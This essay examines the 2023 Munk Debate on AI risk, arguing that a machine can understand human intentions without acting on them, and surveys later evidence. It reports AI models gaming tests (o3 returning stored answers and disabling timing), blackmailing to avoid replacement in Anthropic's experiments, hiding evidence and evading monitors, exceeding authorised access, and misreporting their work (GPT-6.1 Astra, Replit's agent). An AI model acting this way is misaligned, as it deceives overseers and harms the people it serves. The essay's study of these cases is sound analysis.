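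LeCun's view that a superintelligence needs guardrails is also a problem for Mitchell's argument. She assumed that a superintelligence would act on what people mean, and such a system would need no guardrail to stop it from killing everyone. If LeCun is right, understanding what people mean is not enough to make a superintelligence safe.

LeCun's design separates common sense from goals, which Mitchell thought inseparable. He describes common sense as the ability to use models of the world to fill in blanks, for example by predicting what will happen next. A machine could be excellent at this and still have a terrible cost module. He and Mitchell agree that a capable machine would have something like emotions, which LeCun considers inevitable in his design, but he thinks engineers would choose them. His point about orangutans is also a problem for Mitchell's view, because if intelligence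 does not bring a desire to dominate, it is hard to see why it should bring a desire to help.

Mitchell's and LeCun's arguments could be reconciled by using guardrails for weaker machines and relying on understanding once machines become superintelligent. This would help Mitchell with machines that lack common sense, but LeCun wanted superhuman machines to be "subservient" by design too. A better combination is a machine that understands what a person meant and has an engineered objective that makes it act on that understanding. This is coherent, and probably the best case available to the con side. But Mitchell's argument is then no longer a sufficient reason to expect safety, because getting the machine to act on what it understands depends on the engineering LeCun proposed.

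### The bet on language models

LeCun was not optimistic about the AI systems people were already using. He told The Hub that autoregressive language models, which write one word after another, are "intrinsically unsafe". He did not believe making them larger would lead to human-level intelligence, and he bet that within five years they would disappear, replaced by more controllable systems that could perhaps reason and plan. His case against the motion depends heavily on this forecast, because if language models reach human-level intelligence first, people will need to control those models rather than the safer systems he proposed.

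The bet runs until June 2028. In January 2025 LeCun still predicted that better systems would replace language models, but within three to five years, which could mean as late as 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025). In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the same session, he says that the new techniques for learning from video might take a few years to work. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he has also said that language models are useful technology and a "dead end" only as a route to superintelligence. That claim is easier to defend than the bet. In October 2026, language models still power the leading commercial systems, and their developers have added much of the reasoning and planning that LeCun expected from their successors. He has not lost the bet yet, but he would need a very quick reversal to win it.

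LeCun has since left his post at Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). His goal is much the same. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts them with language models, which developers try to make safe through further training. His April 2026 slides still describe the complete architecture as a "long-term vision", nearly four years after the position paper.

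## How Tegmark and Bengio replied, and the answer they left undeveloped

LeCun's guardrails are necessary only if a machine can know what people want and still do something else. Tegmark and Bengio could have made the same point to Mitchell, but neither seems to have told her plainly that a superintelligence might understand a request perfectly and not act on that understanding. They came close on stage, and Bengio came closer in his interview before the debate.

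### The replies on stage

Tegmark spoke first in the rebuttals, just after Mitchell's opening statement. According to Video Highlight, he answered her point about missing evidence by asking for extraordinary evidence that AI was *not* a threat. He also wanted to discuss how likely superhuman AI was and what the plan was for aligning it with human goals. He then asked LeCun how anyone would stop a person from giving an obedient AI goals that could lead to world domination. Bengio also addressed evidence in his rebuttal, saying that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but there is clear evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. Neither man discussed whether a superintelligence would misread a request.

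Tegmark and Bengio had another opportunity when Griffiths asked why an AI would intend to harm people. The reply was probably Tegmark's, since it follows his three routes. The misaligned-goal route covers Mitchell's climate machine, but Mitchell had just said that a superintelligence would know which consequences people did not want. The reply did not explain why a superintelligence might know this and still cause those consequences.

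The best reply came later in the discussion. The speaker is unnamed in the summary, but a later exchange links the example he used to Tegmark. He said that intelligence is a tool that can serve good or bad ends, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have done more harm. He thought it naive to expect a smarter AI to care about humans automatically, and he made a comparison with mammoths that is garbled in the summary. Presumably he meant that being far more intelligent than mammoths did not make humans care whether mammoths survived.

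These remarks separate intelligence from concern for others, as an answer to Mitchell must. But Tegmark, if he was the speaker, was arguing against the idea that intelligence is good in itself, an idea closer to LeCun's position than to Mitchell's. Mitchell claimed that a superintelligence would know what people meant. A listener could agree with the point about Hitler without seeing how it applied to a machine that fixes the climate.

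The examples also have weaknesses as answers to Mitchell. The Hitler example fits Tegmark's malicious route better than it fits the story of a well-meant request that goes wrong. The mammoth comparison concerns indifference, but mammoths did not build humans, train them or ask them for anything. Mitchell could reply that people will do these things with AI, and that this makes a difference.

Twice after this, someone on stage said that superintelligent machines were liable to misinterpret human goals. The first remark came during the exchange about whether one of Tegmark's students at MIT might become another Hitler, along with a warning about how alien such machines' minds could be. If Tegmark or Bengio said it, he was describing the danger in Mitchell's terms and leaving himself open to her objection. The second remark came with a reminder that predictions of superintelligence had failed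 before. That was Mitchell's argument, so she was probably restating the scenario to reject it.

In the last relevant exchange, one speaker, almost certainly Mitchell, said that existing systems cannot think, feel or form goals of their own. Another, probably Bengio, answered that programming a computer to do what people intend is an open problem. Bengio had told Griffiths nearly the same thing. The discussion then turned to ChatGPT, which was trained to please people. Someone pointed out that an engineer can wrap such a system in an outer program that gives it a goal, and that deceiving people might become a step towards that goal. The other side responded that stories about deceptive AI often turn out to involve a human who prompted the system to deceive.

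"Open problem" could mean that people can't express their intentions precisely enough for a computer. Mitchell can answer that a superintelligence would not need a precise statement any more than a good assistant does. But it could also mean that nobody knows how to build a computer that reliably *acts* on people's intentions once it has grasped them. Mitchell's argument does not address this, and the pro side would have done well to say which they meant.

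### Bengio's fuller view

In his interview with The Hub, Bengio supported his claim that there is a mismatch between what people write down and what they mean. He pointed to economics and to more than a decade of research on AI safety and on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

He could have made more use of the comparison with economics against Mitchell. Suppose an employer pays a salesman for each contract he signs. The salesman may sign up customers who will never be able to pay, even though he speaks the employer's language, has plenty of common sense and knows that the employer wanted paying customers. The written terms reward him for sales the employer didn't want, although nobody has misunderstood anybody. With an example like this, he could have explained to Mitchell's audience why a machine with common sense might still do the wrong thing.

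But Bengio described the danger partly as a failure to understand. He said that the mismatch could lead to actions "that maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us." Mitchell would reply that a machine that fails to realise this is not superintelligent. But a moment earlier, Bengio had said that the AI might need "to please us, to fool us," to achieve its goal. A machine that fools people has to know a good deal about what they want and what they will believe. Bengio therefore had two different machines in mind, and Mitchell's objection works only against the one that doesn't realise its actions are bad for us.

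His point about self-preservation doesn't fill the gap, because it explains why a machine with a harmful goal would be hard to stop but not how it came to have that goal. A machine whose goal is to fix the climate in the way people meant also needs to survive until it has finished. It may resist being switched off, which is worrying, but it has no reason to wipe out the people it is working for.

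Bengio came nearest to the missing answer when Griffiths asked what machine intelligence might look like. He said that evolution had given humans all sorts of mechanisms that work well for humanity and are hard to decipher, so engineers might make progress on intellectual abilities without reproducing all of these "guardrails". A machine could then have a person's intellect but lack whatever keeps most people from using it to hurt others. Bengio used the point to argue that such machines would be hard to predict. He could also have used it to explain why a machine that understands people perfectly might not treat them well.

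### Understanding without caring

Mitchell said that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret our goals. A commenter under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* pointed out that the pro side could have agreed and added that the AI would "just not care about them."

A machine cares about human survival, in the sense that matters here, if human survival affects which plan it chooses, whether or not it feels anything. A climate machine that chooses only by the carbon dioxide reading does not care, however well it understands people. This answer is compatible with everything Mitchell says about how well a superintelligence would understand people. It also fits Munk Debates' description of the concern on the debate's page, which refers to AIs that "pursue goals that are antithetical to humanity's interests" and does not mention misread requests.

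Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's design, traced the confusion to the phrase "common sense". People use it both for knowledge of how things are, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and for knowledge of how one ought to behave, such as that it is wrong to murder a friend and take his belongings. He pointed out that a high-functioning sociopath has the first kind and is aware of the second. The sociopath knows that other people consider murder wrong and can predict what they will do to a murderer, but the norm does not motivate him. Byrnes expected AI to turn out like this unless researchers made a specific effort to prevent it and found new technical ideas.

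The weak step in Mitchell's argument, from knowing to doing, is easy to miss partly because the phrase "common sense" covers both kinds.

The sociopath is a good example to put to Mitchell because her evidence comes largely from human psychology, and sociopaths are human. But the example does not prove much about what is usual, since most people who understand their neighbours' wish to live also respect it. Mitchell could say that sociopathy results from a fault in a mind whose parts normally work together, and that there is no reason to expect the same fault in a machine. Byrnes would answer that nobody has yet worked out how to give a machine the normal human arrangement.

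Another commenter noticed that "it would know what we want", as von Wendt remembered Mitchell's claim, is ambiguous. It might mean that a superintelligence could work out what people want from first principles, or only that it would avoid the mistakes of a genie who grants wishes too literally. Von Wendt accepted that a machine might well infer what people mean from its knowledge of the human mind, but he said this had "no direct implications for its goal", which it would have acquired in some other way.

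### Where the goal comes from

Von Wendt attributed the problem to human error rather than to any misunderstanding by the genie. People choose how to train the machine, and a bad choice can leave it with an unwanted goal before anyone gives it an instruction.

Suppose a telephone company trains an AI system to handle complaints and wants it to get faults repaired. Repairs are hard to check, so during training the system earns a point for every complaint that stays closed for a week. If it arranges a repair straight away, 80 out of 100 complaints stay closed, because some repairs fail and the customers call back. If it tells customers that a technician will come in ten days, 95 stay closed. Training strengthens whichever behavior scores higher, so the system learns to promise a technician in ten days.

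The system has also learned a lot about telephone companies. If someone asks what its designers wanted, it answers correctly that they wanted working telephones and used the one-week measure as a stand-in. This knowledge even helps its score, because the system can use it to predict which excuses customers will accept. But the system never earned a point for doing what the designers wanted when that differed from keeping complaints closed.

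Now a manager tells the finished system to get the faults repaired. It understands him, but its response depends on the habits and aims it acquired in training. If it has learned to pursue closed complaints, it can use his request to predict what he is likely to check. It might arrange repairs for the customers he will probably call and put off all the others. This would happen because the company was wrong about what its measure would reward, not because anyone misread an instruction.

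The example could also turn out well. The same training might produce a system that tries to please whoever is talking to it, and so does what the manager asked. Or it might produce a collection of habits that a clear instruction would override. The training objective determines which behaviour scores well during training, but not what the system will pursue afterwards.

Von Wendt's comparison with evolution shows how large this gap can be. People evolved a sex drive because it led to reproduction. The two went together for most of human history, but many people now use reliable contraception to separate them, even though they know why the drive evolved. The telephone company's measure was poor from the start, but the evolutionary example suggests that even a good measure might leave a system pursuing something that only accompanied success during training.

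Unlike evolution, however, engineers have intentions and can look at their results and start again. The telephone company would probably hear from angry customers on the eleventh day, find out about the false promises and train the system differently. LeCun was counting on this kind of gradual correction.

Von Wendt did not think it would work with a very capable machine, because an AI could not correct the mistake in its own goal when keeping that goal is useful for achieving it. If the complaints system plans far enough ahead, it will predict that a new measure would make it close fewer complaints, and it will have a reason to hide what it is doing. This extends Bengio's point about self-preservation from the machine to its goals. But "could not" is too strong. As a commenter replied to von Wendt, not all AIs have goals, not all have stable goals, and not all resist correction. A system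 that has only learned to say "ten days" has no goal to protect. Von Wendt is right only if training produces a machine with lasting aims and enough foresight to defend them.

### Would insight into its goals correct them?

Mitchell could answer the telephone example with her remark that intelligence involves insight into one's own goals. On that view, a truly intelligent system would notice that it was pursuing a stand-in for what the company wanted, and would stop.

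The first half of this is plausible, but the second does not follow. People who use contraception have this insight. They know where their desire came from and what it was for, and they see no reason to serve evolution's purpose instead of their own. People do sometimes give up an aim when they understand it better. A man may realise that he works late only to impress his colleagues, and decide to go home to his family. But he does so because he also loves his family, and the insight alone would not have been enough.

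A machine would likewise need some other concern to see its first aim as mistaken. If training had left it with even a modest concern for people, thinking about its goals might strengthen that concern, and Mitchell would have a good argument. If its only aim were to close complaints, the same thinking would help it close more of them.

Von Wendt considered self-knowledge one of the things that would make AI dangerous. He thought a machine would probably need what Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls "strategic awareness" before it could become uncontrollable. An AI with strategic awareness plans using a model of the world that includes itself. This does not require emotions or conscious experience, and von Wendt thought in 2023 that GPT-4 arguably showed early signs of it. Such a machine would know what it was trying to do, what would happen if it succeeded, and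 how people would react if they found out. This knowledge is very close to the insight Mitchell described, and it would be as useful for deceiving people as for serving them.

Mitchell might reply that this is not real insight, because she thinks human understanding is inseparable from emotion and social judgement. Von Wendt, who admitted that he was no expert, took roughly the opposite view. He thought that human values come from what people feel, and that the prefrontal cortex, which is associated with planning, is "just a tool we use to get what we want". Their disagreement matters less than it may seem, because even if he were right about the human brain, engineers might build machines whose planning and values were more closely connected than ours.

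A commenter on *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* noted that "intelligence" and "logic" both come from a root meaning to gather or to speak, and concluded that an intelligent being should be able to relate to what people say in the way people do. If it did, the commenter argued, it would be friendly, "though not necessarily subservient".

Nobody can tell from the etymology how a machine will behave, and the argument depends on what "relate" means. Most people who hear a cry for help understand it and also feel some urge to respond, but a fraudster may understand it just as well and feel no such urge. The commenter's last qualification is helpful, however, because Mitchell's argument does not require a machine that always obeys. A friendly machine that refused a foolish request would be safe enough, though it would not be the subservient machine LeCun wanted.

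### Norms in human language

The way engineers build language models offers a better reason to expect understanding and decent behaviour to develop together. These systems learn from text written by people, which mixes facts with norms. A newspaper report of a murder conveys that someone died and that this was terrible. Apologies, advice columns and novels show people following norms, breaking them and regretting it. A system that learns to continue such texts will pick up patterns of conduct as well as information.

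This makes Byrnes's distinction less worrying in practice than in theory. A chess program could contain complete information about kindness without that information affecting its moves. But a language model produces the kind of reply that its training has made likely. If it has learned how a considerate person would reply, and training has made that reply the likely one, it does not need a separate motive to reply considerately. A model could in principle have one kind of common sense without the other, but training on human language might usually produce both.

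This would be a good argument for the con side, but Mitchell is not well placed to make it. She told Griffiths that much of what people know about the world and one another comes from experience and is often not well expressed in language. She did not think language models could have the kind of knowledge humans have, because they learn passively from text. If a machine can't learn to understand people from text, it is hard to see how it could learn to care about them that way. Someone who thought more highly of language models could make the argument more easily.

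Human text also contains plenty of bad conduct. Tegmark told Griffiths that people had taught AI to manipulate them by letting it read everything they had written on the internet. A model trained on letters from confidence tricksters as well as letters of condolence can presumably continue either. Which kind it produces will depend partly on its later training, and a badly chosen measure of success at that stage could favour deception. Since 2023, researchers have begun to test whether the norms a system learns from text survive such training.

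### From possible to probable

The genie that understands a wish perfectly but ignores what the wisher wanted has long been familiar on LessWrong, and one of the forum's older essays has a title to the effect that the genie knows but doesn't care. A commenter in von Wendt's thread called this title misleading. The commenter wrote that a machine will not necessarily follow a goal it can understand, but "it won't necessarily fail to", and "There's no proof that the genie will not care."

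This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the distinction between understanding and caring as proof of danger. Like the orthogonality thesis, the distinction shows that a harmful superintelligence is possible, not that one is likely. A commenter quoted in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* described a common shortcut, which is to argue that an AI will probably be unfriendly because most possible minds would be strange and unfriendly to humans. That would follow if engineers picked a mind at random, but they are trying to build something useful, and their methods and limitations rule out most possible minds anyway.

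Von Wendt agreed that nobody wants to throw at random, but thought that people would have to aim extremely well. He cited Russell's observation that a system will often set whatever its designers forgot to mention to an extreme value. He added that there are vastly more possible worlds in which people could not survive than ones in which they could. He borrowed a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Nobody reaches Mars by launching a rocket at the spot where the planet appears in the sky, and people now know about as much about aiming AI as the ancient Romans knew about space flight.

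Someone answered that it may be difficult to create an aligned "Sovereign", an AI that acts on the world by its own decisions, but that it is easy to avoid creating any Sovereign. Von Wendt liked the idea and even thought it was humanity's only hope, but he wasn't sure that people, including those at Meta, would be sensible enough to hold back.

The same thread contains a more technical argument about Bengio's claim that almost any goal makes certain steps useful. It comes from a draft on instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with different goals would tend to take similar steps to achieve them. The draft's example is Sia, a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. If Sia has N options and no bias, she picks each with a probability of 1/N. According to the draft, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that give her more choices later. But this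 only means that she picks such an option with a probability greater than 1/N. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but hardly anyone will choose either.

Similarly, Sia might be very unlikely to exterminate humanity even if she is more likely to do that than to take up gardening. If she had a million options and her bias made extermination a hundred times more likely than the average option, its probability would still be only 1 in 10,000.

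This argument is weak because it considers one option at a time. Few people asked to pick a number would pick 500,000,000, but many would pick an even number. Similarly, a huge number of plans may take the land, energy or raw materials people need to live, and there could be a considerable chance that Sia chooses one of them even if each is very unlikely. Von Wendt made the related point that killing everyone may not be useful for most goals, but staying in existence and controlling resources are. Random desires are also a poor model of a trained system, because training can make some goals much more likely than chance would, including both decent goals and goals like keeping complaints closed.

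In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Joshua Gans gave reasons for optimism that do not depend on a machine caring about people. He firmly supported the con side before and after the debate, though he found none of the speakers convincing. He summarised Mitchell as saying that if superintelligent machines did arrive, "their very intelligence will stop them from destroying the planet."

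Gans himself asked why such a machine would kill everyone. He argued that doing so would not be easy, and that people would be more of a threat to the machine if it went to war with them than if it left them alone. Space contains far more resources than Earth, and a patient machine that does not yet know what it will need would be wise not to wreck a planet it might later use. He also expected the machine to improve itself slowly, because it would have the same trouble controlling its smarter successors that people have in controlling it.

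These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would start a war. They are less reassuring about Tegmark's rainforest example, in which people destroyed species without ever considering what they would lose by fighting them. Gans also acknowledged that the machine might use "some other control mechanisms" on people, probably without their noticing. A permanent loss of control can also count as an existential catastrophe, so Gans's scenario may support the pro side even if everyone survives.

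According to Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, a podcast's commentators strongly agreed with Mitchell that scenarios of misguided superintelligence were speculation unsupported by the AI of the day. They were entitled to ask for evidence, but the absence of superintelligent machines in 2023 could not show how such machines would behave, so it did not support Mitchell's confidence about them either.

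### What each side still has to prove

How much the pro side has to prove depends on what counts as a threat. As quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, Tegmark said on stage, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." By that standard, the pro side would nearly win by showing that a machine could understand people and not care about them. But almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and LeCun called the risk negligible, not zero. The motion is interesting only if it means the probability is high enough to worry about.

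Tegmark and Bengio would therefore have to show that the usual ways of training AI have a real chance of producing capable machines with harmful aims, that engineers might not find these aims in time, and that the machines could get enough power to act on them. Tegmark's remarks about competition and Bengio's about self-preservation bear on the last two points. Bengio addressed the first by pointing to the mismatch between words and intentions, but he did not explain why it would remain once a machine understood the intentions.

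Mitchell has more to prove, because her conclusion was stronger. She needs a reason to expect that machines which understand human norms will also follow them, and it has to apply to the kind of machines companies are building. Her view that general intelligence comes with human values would be enough if it were true, but it is a conjecture about minds that nobody has built. Training on human language might provide a better reason.

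Gans thought that Mitchell and Bengio agreed more than they realised, and that they still differed only because one was optimistic and the other pessimistic, with no solid evidence to settle the matter. That was reasonable the morning after the debate. But researchers can already test part of the disagreement, without waiting for superintelligence, by asking an AI system what its designers wanted and then watching whether it does it.

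## What AI systems since 2023 show about understanding and doing

Mitchell's objection implies that more capable AI systems will be better at working out what people mean, and that a system that understands this will act on it. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers can test both predictions on existing AI. Since 2023, companies have turned chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks by writing code, sending emails and operating other software. Testers have watched what these agents do when the easiest way to succeed is not the way the user had in mind.

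### Do more capable systems understand requests better?

An older AI program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to drive in circles to collect points, and never finished the race. Mitchell could fairly have called it dumb. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, explained in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that its designers wanted something else. METR found that the language models of 2025 understood their designers' intentions much better, and could describe which behaviour was undesirable and explain why.

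The latest chatbots also match or exceed most people in their ability to communicate, Peter, West and Riemer report in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, based on their meta-analysis of earlier studies. This supports Mitchell only indirectly, because a system can write a well-judged letter of sympathy and still misjudge what a manager wants when he asks for some faults to be repaired.

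Mitchell has also collected evidence on the other side. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she describes a school arithmetic problem to which researchers added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, including the smaller kiwis. To get it right, a system has to recognise that their size doesn't matter to the person asking. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Companies have since replaced the leading models, but Mitchell wrote that such puzzling failures have not gone away.

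On balance, the evidence favours the first prediction, although the models' understanding was uneven. On some tasks, METR's most closely studied model consistently thought that its cheating was what the user wanted.

However, this progress poses a problem for Mitchell's argument, because it came mainly from training on text, without the emotions and social life that she expected to give a machine decent values. If machines can learn much of what people mean this way, she can't assume that a machine that understands people will also have decent values.

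### METR's test of o3

METR's 2025 report deals mostly with o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The testers gave o3 tasks in software development and AI research, which they had first tried on people to make sure the instructions were clear.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The scoring software had already computed the correct result to check the program's output against. o3 found this stored result and returned it instead of writing the program. It also disabled a function the software needed for accurate timing, so its submission appeared almost infinitely fast. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task.

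METR then asked o3 whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention. It asked ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea.

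To check whether o3 had simply not realised that the testers minded, METR added instructions to one task and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original wording, and in 19 when the testers asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR told o3 that the task would help scientists whose research had real consequences, it still planned to cheat in 14 runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, reprints some of METR's figures.

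People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing so.

According to METR, training strengthens cheating because cheating often gets a high score, as it did with the telephone company's closed complaints. METR's tests also probably resembled the settings where developers train models to score well more than those where they train them to follow instructions. METR thought that more training in following instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop the cheating on tasks that a computer scores. It also warned that a model punished whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

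MIRI's report contains a less serious example from OpenAI, where a system used to score answers during training gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of these answers, and several models ended up fixated on creatures, even though nobody had asked for goblins and no user had worded a request badly.

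### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of behaviour more harmful than cheating on a programming test. The researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into imaginary companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone, according to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reproduces Anthropic's highlights. They gave each model a harmless business goal, then told it either that a newer model was about to replace it or that the company was changing direction in a way that conflicted with its goal.

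The study grew out of an earlier test of Claude Opus 4. As Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment*, that model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In the larger study, models from every developer did something malicious in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Some acknowledged ethical limits and then crossed them. The researchers stressed that these models "would normally refuse harmful requests" (quoted in TechTalks, *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, 2025).

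This does not look like a misread request, because the companies in the scenarios had not asked for blackmail in any wording. Blackmail also requires a good understanding of people, since the blackmailer has to know what his victim wants to keep secret. The models used what they knew about a person against him, so these experiments are a better illustration than METR's of the answer missing from the pro side's case.

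But the researchers made blackmail unusually attractive. According to the system card for Claude, the report Anthropic published with the model, they designed the original scenario so that the only options were blackmail or accepting replacement. An employee about to lose his job can appeal to his boss, ask a colleague for help or look for another job. The results show what models may do when people remove such alternatives, but not how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

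### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of measuring a cheat

A year later, METR found that cheating had become common enough to spoil one of its main measurements. It normally estimates how many hours a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

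The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated. Counting them as failures, as METR (2026) usually does, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because there was so little data on long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It said Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software, though prompts and exact task wording can affect that rate.

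METR doesn't report asking Sol whether it had followed the user's intentions, so this study shows less about understanding than the one on o3. Other signs suggest that Sol knew people would object. OpenAI told METR about incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR observed the model reasoning about the tests it was in. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its system card.

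METR took some comfort from how obvious the misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection, and that outside testers could rule this out only with deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR said this review did not change its conclusions but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

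### A model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within security boundaries and within what a user has authorised it to do.

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, reprinted in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, but better at completing difficult tasks without help.

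If understanding a request were enough to make a system carry it out as intended, GPT-6.1 Astra should have been at least as faithful as the weaker model before it. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can get better at finishing tasks without getting better at understanding people. OpenAI gave no figures in the interview, so outsiders cannot tell how much less faithful the model was. Still, across these three models, faithfulness to the user neither rose nor fell steadily with ability.

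Jain's account also explains why the fault is hard to remove. She said that developers have to balance staying within scope against "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task becomes difficult. A user who asks an agent to book a train ticket doesn't want it to stop at the first error message, but he doesn't want it to use a colleague's password either. Training that rewards persistence may encourage the agent both to keep trying after an error and to use the password, even if it knows that the user would approve only of the first.

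### Did the understanding guide the act?

Mitchell's defenders can resist these findings by pointing out that o3 had already made its plan when it answered "no" ten times. It may have judged the plan as it would have judged a stranger's, and that judgement may have played no part in its decision. People also condemn things in calm conversation that they did without thinking. On this reading, o3 could recognise cheating, but nobody has shown that it recognised its own cheating at the time.

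METR's other results make this less likely. The testers put the instruction to use intended methods in the prompt before o3 began, so o3 had it when it planned. OpenAI also ran an automatic classifier designed by METR over the private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 cases that looked most like reward hacking and ten others picked at random. In the flagged cases, METR found o3 reasoning about the cheating while it worked.

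Even written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* makes this point about that model and adds that weaker monitoring matters more as models gain autonomy. But METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice that it had done so. Complicated cheating is therefore easier to detect from written reasoning than a simple habit that doesn't require any.

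The models may also have treated the tests as games. METR acknowledged that o3 might have taken some tasks as puzzles where an unconventional solution was part of the challenge, and that even the version about helping scientists was probably recognisable as contrived. In that case o3 may have misunderstood the situation after all, which would fit Mitchell's argument. The "no" answers are harder to explain this way, because somebody who thinks a trick is allowed will normally say so.

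A related criticism of the blackmail experiments is that language models learn from novels and films in which a threatened machine turns on its makers, so a researcher who gives a model a threat, a secret and no other way out is practically prompting it to blackmail someone. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes the classicist Joseph Howley, who called the models "cooperative role-playing systems" and thought Anthropic was getting just the breathless coverage it had hoped for.

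Howley's role-play reading is plausible, and it is a good reason not to conclude that Claude was afraid of being replaced. It supports Mitchell's position much less, because a model with access to a real email account can send a real threat while playing a part, and the threat is no less serious to its recipient if the model feels nothing. The reading also weakens the hope that models will learn decent conduct from human writing, since understanding the user's wishes doesn't determine which part a model plays.

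### Mitchell on misbehaving chatbots

Mitchell has followed these findings. Her column "Why AI chatbots lie to us" appeared in *Science* on 24 July 2025, according to her list of *Essays and Book Reviews*. In a post titled *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*, she said it was about why chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were "misbehaving in all kinds of ways".

In the Yale Review essay a year later, she questioned whether AI systems should be described as individual minds. She described how some scholars compare them instead to writing, libraries and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. On that view, the agent that goes "rogue" out of a humanlike urge for power is a metaphor that leads governments towards more aggressive regulation, such as limits on the computing power used for training.

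Mitchell also wrote that language models have no body, no conception of themselves and "no self-generated desires or motivations", whereas people mostly have "a profound caring about the consequences of our actions". This is very close to the answer that Tegmark and Bengio left undeveloped, because she was describing systems that can discuss human wishes fluently but lack what makes most people respect those wishes.

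She would not accept that this refutes her, because she denies that such systems understand language as people do. The word "jagged" in her title refers to their uneven abilities. They may solve an advanced mathematical problem and then fail at one meant for children. Even after developers have trained them extensively to refuse dangerous requests, users can persuade them to comply. She can say that a true superintelligence would have none of these gaps, and that its understanding would include the caring.

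But jagged systems fall between the two kinds of machine in her 2023 argument, those that understand people and those that lack common sense. A jagged system understands people well enough to be useful and sometimes to deceive them, but it isn't reliable. Companies have good commercial reasons to give such a system power, and its partial understanding does not guarantee that it will use that power as they intended.

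### Have people withheld autonomy?

Companies have given a lot of autonomy to systems with known faults, though not quite the unchecked autonomy that Mitchell warned against. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June 2026, the day METR published its findings about the cheating. By 9 July, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was launching the whole GPT-5.6 family worldwide. OpenAI added safeguards, and METR did not think Sol could fully automate AI research. Neither the company nor the testers regarded the cheating as a reason to withhold the model from the public.

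Smaller firms have been incautious too. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a live database during a test project and then denied it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agent misunderstood its task or disregarded it. Either way, someone had given it the power to delete data that people were using. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised new safety measures.

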